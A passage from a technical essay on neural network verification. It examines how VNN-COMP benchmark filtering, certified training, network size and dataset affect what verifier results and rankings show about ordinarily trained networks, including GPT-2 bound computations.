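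| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 | 8 |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the IBP loss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The team describes the IBP term as regularisation. Its weight of 0.01 is small but could still make a real difference to verification, since Kaulen and colleagues found that weights of only 0.001 to 0.002 gave some of the best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The benchmark can't show how much difference it makes, because the networks also differ in depth, patch size and training radius.

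All queries use radius 1/255. The team removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example in 100 steps with up to 1,000 restarts, and images that a CROWN-like method could easily prove robust. They then kept 100 of the remaining images at random for each network. For the first network, testing at half the training radius probably made more of the images robust.

The best tools should therefore mostly return proofs and timeouts. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries and refuted none. In 2024, it proved 84 under the same 100-second limit. If the queries were equally hard in both years, the verifier has improved considerably. A fixed filter is useful for comparing results across years.

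However, the filter also makes false proofs hard to detect. The organisers count a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and this benchmark has few or no counterexamples. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT queries and received full marks, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5. On CIFAR100, ACT proved only 35 queries, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's proofs on ViT may be correct, but a tool that answered "robust" every time without checking would have got the same score.

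The 2024 report by Brix and colleagues describes an error that made Marabou's proofs on the ViT benchmark unreliable. The competition version of Marabou passed these queries to Gurobi, which could wrongly report that no counterexample existed. The α,β-CROWN team, which helped discover the error, acknowledges that the filtered benchmark may not reveal such errors and refers readers to *SoundnessBench*.

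### What the share of solved queries measures

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR100 queries and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet queries. The solved queries include counterexamples as well as proofs, and the benchmarks leave out every image that CROWN can prove robust, so these percentages are not certified accuracies.

We can estimate certified accuracy by adding these images back. On CIFAR100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 167 queries that it did not refute, or 76%. Averaged over the medium and large networks, CROWN alone proves 29.5% of test images, and another 10.4% are undecided after CROWN and PGD. If the verifier can prove 76% of the undecided images, certified accuracy is about

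29.5% + 0.76 × 10.4% ≈ 37.4%.

For TinyImageNet, the verifier proved 139 of the 162 queries that it did not refute, or 86%, which gives

13.5% + 0.86 × 8.3% ≈ 20.7%.

So the benchmark with the higher share of solved queries has the network with much lower certified accuracy. These rough estimates assume that the 2026 queries are typical of the undecided images in 2022.

Comparing training methods this way is even more misleading. If a tool proved half of the undecided images on both the adversarially trained ResNet-4B at radius 2/255 and the large CIFAR-100 network with combined training, the two benchmarks would have the same share of solved queries under identical filters. But the tool and CROWN together would have proved only 50% of the images that survive PGD on ResNet-4B, compared with 88% on the CIFAR-100 network. Most of the difference comes from images that the filter removes.

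A filter also depends on the methods used to build it. An image that CROWN proves instantly may be difficult for a tool with other bounds, but the benchmark can't measure this difference because the filter removed the image. Challenging Certified Training depends even more on one tool, since Kaulen selected its queries by how long α,β-CROWN took on them.

Some benchmarks include easy queries. SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track in 2026. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and 27% as many proofs. About two thirds of its counterexamples came from the text benchmark safeNLP. It also solved 149 of 150 queries on a malware classification benchmark. A tool's total therefore includes both strictly filtered queries and very easy ones.

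### Benchmarks that don't fit the pattern

Some benchmarks in the competition use networks with standard rather than certified training. The ERAN benchmark of 2021, for example, had two such networks, one ReLU and one sigmoid, because its proposers wanted to compare these two kinds of unit. The radii were 0.015 and 0.012, about a seventh and an eighth of the common MNIST radius of 0.1.

The Marabou team's three CIFAR-10 networks were probably also trained in the ordinary way, since Bak and colleagues list the optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs but no robust training method. The perturbation radii of 0.012 and 0.024, about 3/255 and 6/255, are not especially small, but each query covers only one wrong label instead of nine, so a proof has much less to rule out. The CORA benchmark also includes three naturally trained networks, though most of their queries probably have counterexamples.

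Networks with few inputs are another exception, because a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons. The cGAN benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 queries in 2026. LinearizeNN, an aircraft-taxiing controller combined with an image generator, has four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 of its queries. Tools also do well on the ACAS Xu networks. For these networks, training may matter less than the number of inputs.

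Certified training is also used outside image classification. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The α,β-CROWN team trained the controller with CT-BaB, a form of certified training that uses branch and bound. The network has only six inputs, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved any queries, and they solved all 80. A network with few inputs and certified training can therefore still be hard for some tools to verify.

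Synthetic benchmarks are difficult because of how their networks are constructed, rather than because of ordinary training. For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. He turned each formula into a network with one input for each of its 2 to 100 variables. One part of the network evaluates the formula, and the other checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so Manino knows every correct answer in advance. Four tools solved all 100 queries, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

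Three other benchmarks test verifiers in similar ways. TLL Verify Bench uses randomly generated networks with a special lattice structure, SoundnessBench hides counterexamples, and ReluSplitter makes existing networks harder to verify.

### Training methods in the 2026 benchmarks

The 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks in the regular track and six in the extended track. These counts come from the descriptions by Ladner and colleagues and the 2022 description of the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet networks.

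| Training | Benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Certified, or with a bound in the loss, for at least one network | CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT, CORA, Challenging Certified Training, LSNC-ReLU | 6 |
| Adversarial only | YOLO, safeNLP | 2 |
| Ordinary only | cGAN | 1 |
| Synthetic or altered networks | SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench, SoundnessBench, ReluSplitter | 4 |
| Described, but training method not stated | ACAS Xu, VGGNet16, NN4Sys, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, Collins RUL, traffic signs, distribution shift, MetaRoom, cersyve | 10 |
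| No description | The malware benchmark and all six in the extended track | 7 |

The ViT and CORA benchmarks each belong in more than one row because one of the ViT networks had only adversarial training and three of the nine CORA networks had ordinary training. Adversarial training without a bound therefore appears in three benchmarks and ordinary training in two. The cGAN networks count as ordinary because the "adversarial" in their name refers to training an image generator against a second network that judges its images, not to attacks on the input.

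The proposers' descriptions leave it unclear how the networks were trained in 17 of the 30 benchmarks. Many of these networks probably had ordinary training, since proposers have little reason to mention the default. If all ten benchmarks in the fifth row used ordinary training, it would appear in twelve benchmarks, twice as many as training with a bound.

Even then, the competition would include few proofs for ordinary image classifiers at the usual radii. Four of the ten benchmarks involve image classification. No tool has proved any query on the traffic-sign networks, which use binary weights. Some VGGNet16 queries change only one pixel. The distribution-shift queries vary an image through a generator trained to produce one kind of distortion. In MetaRoom, where α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 queries, the camera moves by as little as 0.01 mm or turns by as little as 0.00025 degrees.

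## What results on easily verified networks show about ordinary ones

Most proofs in the competition concern networks whose training, size or queries were chosen so that verifiers could finish. These results do not by themselves show that a similar ordinary network is also robust, that the winning verifier is the best one for that network, or that a tool that has verified a network with 100 million parameters can handle an ordinary one with ten million.

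### What a certificate covers

A proof of robustness applies to one set of weights, one region of inputs and one property. The verifier computes its bounds from those weights, so the proof doesn't extend to a network with different weights, even if the two networks agree on every test image.

Suppose a network with a single input x has a margin of 1 everywhere, and a second network has the margin

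1 − 200 · [ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)].

The bracket is zero everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, and it peaks at 0.01 when x = 0.51, where the second network's margin is −1. For a test input of 0.45 and a radius of 0.1, the first network is robust and the second is not. A random input between 0 and 1 has a 1% chance of landing where the second network fails. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the failing region can take up a far smaller share of the box.

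A certificate for one network can carry over to a second if someone proves that the first network's margin is at least some δ throughout the region and that the two networks' margins differ by less than δ there. But that proof has to cover the second network's behaviour on every input in the region, so it is itself a verification problem.

A proof about a network may not hold when the network is used, even if the weights are identical, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while a network in use computes with rounded numbers. To deal with this, Ladner and colleagues report, the organisers of the 2026 competition checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the network's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample received full points, but the counterexample didn't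 count against another tool's proof. The organisers could therefore accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same query when the output was close to the property's boundary.

Some certificates cover a procedure built around a network. In randomised smoothing, the user adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote on the label. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certified robustness, point out that the guarantee requires the user to follow this procedure and holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. On their leaderboard, which runs to August 2022, only smoothing had certified any images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at radius 1/255, and its best result was 38.2%. A user who runs the network once per photograph, without noise, doesn't get that guarantee.

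A proof at radius 0.1 covers every smaller radius around the same image, but no larger radius and no other image. Results on a whole test set can be used to estimate how often proofs will succeed on new images from the same source. In the comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, the verifier proved the bound-trained network robust on 95.62% of 10,000 images, so it should be able to do the same for about that share of new images, give or take 0.4 percentage points. This estimate doesn't identify which of the new images are robust, and it applies only to that network.

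Proving a property for one network doesn't prove it for a similar one, so verification can require many separate proofs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark, for example, has 45 networks and ten properties. Tools check the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 queries.

If IBP training has produced networks with provable robustness on several datasets, another network trained the same way will probably be provably robust too, although someone still has to run the verifier to confirm it. Such results give no reason to expect proofs for networks trained differently.

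### Rankings change with training and size

A ranking of verifiers might carry over to ordinary networks better than a certificate would, because a ranking is useful even if it is only roughly right. Li and colleagues tested this on networks that differed in size and training, using a toolbox of more than 20 verification and training methods.

| Networks | Verifiers that did best | Verifiers that did badly |
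|---|---|---|
| Relatively small | Exact verifiers | Semidefinite methods, usually too slow |
| Larger | Linear relaxations | Exact verifiers, too slow; other bounds, too loose |
| CROWN-IBP training | IBP and CROWN | All the others |

On the larger networks, the weakest methods certified almost 0% of images. Linear relaxations certified more, but still far below the upper bound from PGD attacks.

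The last row shows most clearly why a ranking of verifiers on certifiably trained networks shouldn't be assumed to hold on ordinary ones. IBP's bounds are among the loosest on an ordinary network, yet it was one of only two methods that worked well on networks trained with CROWN-IBP. Someone who chose a verifier from those results alone could pick IBP and then prove almost nothing on an ordinary network of the same size. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the mismatch between training and verification bounds described earlier.

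This reversal matters less for current tools because many try quick bounds before they search, as Mao and colleagues did in *CTBENCH*. Such a tool can't do much worse than IBP on an IBP-trained network. It may still do worse than another tool on an ordinary network, where the result depends mostly on the search.

For a network without certified training, Li and colleagues recommend the most precise verifier that can finish on a network of that size. They found that no exact method could finish within a day per input on large models.

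They also report that one ranking did hold on small and medium networks, where adversarial training methods came out in the same order by certified robustness as by accuracy under strong attacks. This ranks training methods rather than verifiers, but it suggests that attacks can be a reasonable guide to which ordinary network is more robust when proofs are unavailable.

### Rankings change with the dataset

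König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, compared eight exact verifiers on 79 image classifiers taken from earlier verification research. They used 100 images per network and allowed an hour per query. They ran every tool with its default settings, as most users would, whereas competition teams can adapt their tools to the benchmarks beforehand.

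Three of the verifiers ran on graphics processors. β-CROWN is a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, and BaDNB is part of the OVAL framework. These results are for ReLU networks at radius 0.012 (about 3/255), with 2,500 queries per dataset.

| Verifier | MNIST, solved | MNIST, software errors | MNIST, timeouts | CIFAR-10, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,247 | 251 | 2 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 301 | 96 | 1,639 |
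| BaDNB | 1,188 | 1,312 | 0 | 2,332 |

BaDNB came last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. It never timed out on MNIST, but 1,312 queries ended in errors, often because the tool didn't support the network's structure. It solved all the others. Errors also far outnumbered timeouts on CIFAR-10, where MN-BaB timed out 31 times and β-CROWN 20 times. The change in ranking therefore has more to do with software compatibility than with the algorithms' speed.

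The two datasets also tested different abilities. On MNIST, the three tools together proved 2,180 queries and found counterexamples for 128. On CIFAR-10, they proved 102, none of which was proved by all three tools, and found counterexamples for 2,262. BaDNB's first place on CIFAR-10 therefore mostly reflects its ability to refute queries, and could be a poor guide to which tool would prove the most on a robust CIFAR-10 network.

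Among the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors, nnenum fell from second place on MNIST, with 1,754 queries solved, to last on CIFAR-10, with 76. Software errors stopped it on 1,400 of the CIFAR-10 queries, and it exceeded the three-gigabyte memory limit on the other 1,024. The memory limit may not explain all of those 1,024 failures, because when König and colleagues gave nnenum more memory on MNIST, it mostly timed out on the extra queries instead of solving them.

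The rankings held up much better when only the radius changed. König and colleagues repeated the experiment at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. Across all nine combined, both groups of verifiers ranked in the same order as at 0.012 on each dataset. Results still differed at individual radii. For example, on MNIST, Marabou was well behind most of its competitors at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones.

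A lower-ranked verifier can also solve queries that the leader can't. On CIFAR-10, with an hour per query, Neurify solved 915 queries and VeriNet solved 841. Running each for half an hour per query would have solved 963 in the same total processor time. For an ordinary network of unknown difficulty, splitting an hour between two different tools may work better than spending it all on the winner of a benchmark.

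In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT took the first three places in both tracks, in the same order. In the regular track, PyRAT solved slightly more queries than NeuralSAT (2,679 to 2,637), but NeuralSAT produced more proofs (1,639 to 1,586). Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on whether a user needs proofs or counterexamples.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. König and colleagues mixed networks from many sources and did not group the results by training method. A direct test would run several tools on networks with identical layers but different training, then rank the tools only by how many proofs each one finds. The competition's CORA benchmark has suitable networks, and the organisers publish every tool's answers, so this comparison would need no new experiments. It would be small, however, because the benchmark yields few proofs.

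### Robust networks with known answers

The studies by Li and König tested what are now older tools, and both used networks for which the true answer was often unknown. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* uses VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks whose robustness is proved mathematically, so the correct answer is known. Users can make a query harder in steps without changing that answer.

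One construction uses pairs of neurons that receive the same quantity s with different constants added. Take

ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1), with s between −1 and 1.

This difference is never negative, because the first neuron's input is always larger. But the triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately and gives a lower bound of about −0.405, reached at s = −0.1. The network averages many such differences and adds a constant to get the correct label's score, while every other label scores zero. With a constant of 0.3, the true margin is at least 0.3, but the relaxed bound is about −0.105, so the verifier has to split.

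Suppose there are 100 pairs, each with an independent s. Splitting a pair can raise its bound from −0.405 to at most 0.2, so the average is high enough for a proof only after the verifier has split at least 18 pairs in every case, which means more than 260,000 cases. The verifier needs no splits if it has a constraint that the first neuron's output in each pair is at least the second's.

On this network, a tool with constraints that link neurons could easily beat a tool with a much faster search. Another construction tests the opposite strength by setting the radius just below the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, so that even small errors in the bounds prevent a proof. Other constructions use transformer attention layers or convolutional networks in which each layer shrinks any change in its input.

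Tests of five leading verifiers showed that different constructions exposed different weaknesses. They also revealed a bug in one widely used verifier and several problems with numerical tolerances. Such errors are much easier to detect when the correct answer is known, because any counterexample reported on a network known to be robust must be wrong.

VeriStress-GT's networks are artificial, so a ranking of tools on them doesn't carry over to ordinary networks either. They are more useful for explaining why a tool fails. The paper proposes a "Difficulty Profile", a set of measurements of the different sources of difficulty in a query. If an ordinary network's profile shows that loose relaxations are the main obstacle, results on artificial networks with the same obstacle are probably more relevant to it than an overall competition score.

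### The number of parameters is a poor measure of size

VeriStress-GT also includes a network that can be arbitrarily large and still easy to verify. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the first layers compute

t + ReLU(0.4 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.6),

where t is a constant. Both ReLUs are inactive throughout the interval, so the result is always t. Interval arithmetic finds this immediately. The remaining layers receive a constant, and the verifier can settle the query by running them once, whether they have a thousand parameters or a billion.

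Real benchmarks contain milder versions of this effect. TLL Verify Bench has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero because the proposer combined separate computation paths into large fully connected layers.

VGGNet16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, is the largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe. It was designed for accuracy, and their description doesn't suggest that it was trained for verification. Its benchmark has 18 queries and a total time limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes per query. Some queries allow changes to a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 inputs (three colour values at each of 224 × 224 positions).

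Verifying a network when one input changes is very different from verifying it when every input changes. VGGNet16's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions, so changing one input can affect at most 576 neurons in that layer and 1,600 in the second, out of 3.2 million in each. The other neurons in these layers keep fixed values, so they are stable. The effect spreads in later layers, but the verifier starts with far fewer neurons to consider.

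A proof for one changed pixel on VGGNet16 is not evidence that a tool can prove ordinary robustness on a network of that size, or even on a much smaller one. In *CTBENCH*, where every pixel could change, the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of ten images on PGD-trained networks less than a tenth as large. The VGGNet16 benchmark's description doesn't list the radii, and a single total of solved queries would count a one-pixel proof the same as a proof for the whole image.

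### Small controllers and language models

The ACAS Xu networks are much smaller, with only about 13,000 parameters each. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the lowest of its five output scores determines the advice to the pilot. The queries don't share a common radius because each property specifies its own range of aircraft states.

Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 regular-track queries unsolved. Of these, 178 were in the CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, ViT, YOLO, cGAN, traffic signs and Challenging Certified Training benchmarks. At most 31 of the unsolved queries could therefore be from ACAS Xu, so α,β-CROWN solved at least 155 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, or 83%.

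Success on ACAS Xu is progress on networks that nobody trained for easy verification, but it depends heavily on their having only five inputs. Splitting each input's range in half produces 2^5 = 32 smaller boxes. Doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image produces 2^784, or about 10^236. The ACAS Xu results are therefore good evidence about other small controllers with few inputs, but weak evidence about image classifiers.

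Researchers have recently begun to compute bounds for language models with ordinary training. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The property is that the most likely next token stays the same across a region of small numerical changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. The region includes a sentence with a word replaced only if the replacement's embedding is that close to the original's.

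GPT-2 scores each of 50,257 possible tokens, and computing detailed bounds for all the scores would take too much work. The method therefore builds a zonotope for a smaller set of scores. These scores share the zonotope's variables, so effects common to two scores can cancel when the method compares them.

The researchers tested 50 samples at each of three radii. They also tested BERT-tiny, a sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters. The method uses a safety multiplier, and some certificates were wrong when it was set to 1.5. At 2.0, the researchers found no wrong certificates among 450 combinations of sample and radius, but the headline certification rate at radius 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. If the multiplier's safety rests on such tests, these certificates are weaker evidence than an exact proof. The 450 combinations came from only 150 samples, and even if those samples were independent,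 finding no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner et al., 2026) uses the CORA toolbox to bound GPT-2 block by block. The paper notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness. A positive answer is still a proof, but a verifier can fail to prove a true property because the shape enclosing a layer's possible values is too large. The paper also cites ZonoGPT, 2026 work by NeuralSAT's developers towards an abstract domain (a type of enclosing shape) for large GPT models.

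GPT-2 is more than ten times as large as the PGD-trained classifiers on which exact verification failed, but this doesn't mean verifiers can now handle larger ordinary networks in general. The region, the property and the kind of answer all differ between the two cases. GPT-2 is also small by current standards.

Memory is another obstacle for large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) report in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations of IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN have to keep the weights and the relaxation's coefficients on a single graphics processor. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to divide this data among several processors. This lets a tool compute bounds for a network that previously didn't fit, but it doesn't tighten them, so the bounds on a large ordinary network may still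 be too loose for a proof.

### Changing the network or improving the search

If results on easily verified networks don't carry over to ordinary ones, researchers can either make more networks easy to verify or build verifiers that work better on ordinary networks. Xiao and colleagues favour the first approach, which they call co-design. They argue that developers should choose the training method with the verifier in mind, as they themselves did with their stability penalty.

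Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that methods of this kind don't verify the original network, whether they train for stability or replace ReLUs with linear units in a finished network.

The verification tool VeriStable leaves the network unchanged and looks for stable neurons after each split. A neuron can be unstable over the whole region but stable in part of it. In the earlier example y = −a − b, fixing a as active makes b inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split on b.

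Duong and colleagues illustrate the method by trying to prove that the first output of a small network is always larger than the second. The network has two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. Initially all four neurons are unstable, and the lower bound on the difference between the outputs is −0.166. The tool solves linear programs to tighten the bounds on the neurons' inputs. This raises the lower bound for one neuron from −0.16 to 0, which makes that neuron stable and reduces the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons from 16 to 8. The lower bound on the difference between the outputs improves to −0.094.

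VeriStable then splits on another neuron. The bound is 0.0001 when that neuron is inactive, just enough for a proof, but it is still negative, at −0.0941, when the neuron is active, so the search continues there. VeriStable processes both cases in parallel and sometimes restarts the search using information from the earlier search, a technique from programs that solve logical formulas.

Using all of these techniques, VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the tool it extends. Parallel processing and restarts contributed to this gain, so it doesn't measure the effect of stability alone. It also doesn't mean that VeriStable can handle networks 12 times as large. The team has continued to develop NeuralSAT, and the tool's 2026 description cites the VeriStable work. NeuralSAT came fourth in that year's competition, so the method is competitive, but ordinary networks remain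 hard to verify.

Supporters of co-design can reply that the owner can deploy the retrained network in place of the original, so the proof covers the network that people use. Accuracy was lower than with PGD training, by between about 0.3 percentage points for Xiao and colleagues' penalty on MNIST and 21 points for IBP training on CIFAR-10. The owner also has to repeat any other tests, because two networks with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes.

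This reply works for a developer who controls training and can accept the loss. But an outside auditor assessing a network already in use, or an owner who no longer has the training data, needs a verifier that works on the existing weights.

Some modifications avoid the objection. If a verifier has proved that a ReLU is active throughout the region, replacing it with a linear unit doesn't change the network's answers there, so a proof for the new network also covers the old one. Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, replaced ReLUs that rarely changed state on the training images. Those ReLUs could still change state on other inputs, so the new network could give different answers and needed its own proof.

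The two approaches can also work together, and improving the search may not be enough. Suppose each split makes two other neurons stable. A network with 30 unstable neurons then needs at most ten splits in a row, which reduces the worst case from about a billion combinations to 1,024. With 3,000 unstable neurons, the same rule still leaves up to 2^1000 combinations. That number becomes manageable only if the verifier starts with much tighter bounds or training leaves fewer neurons unstable.
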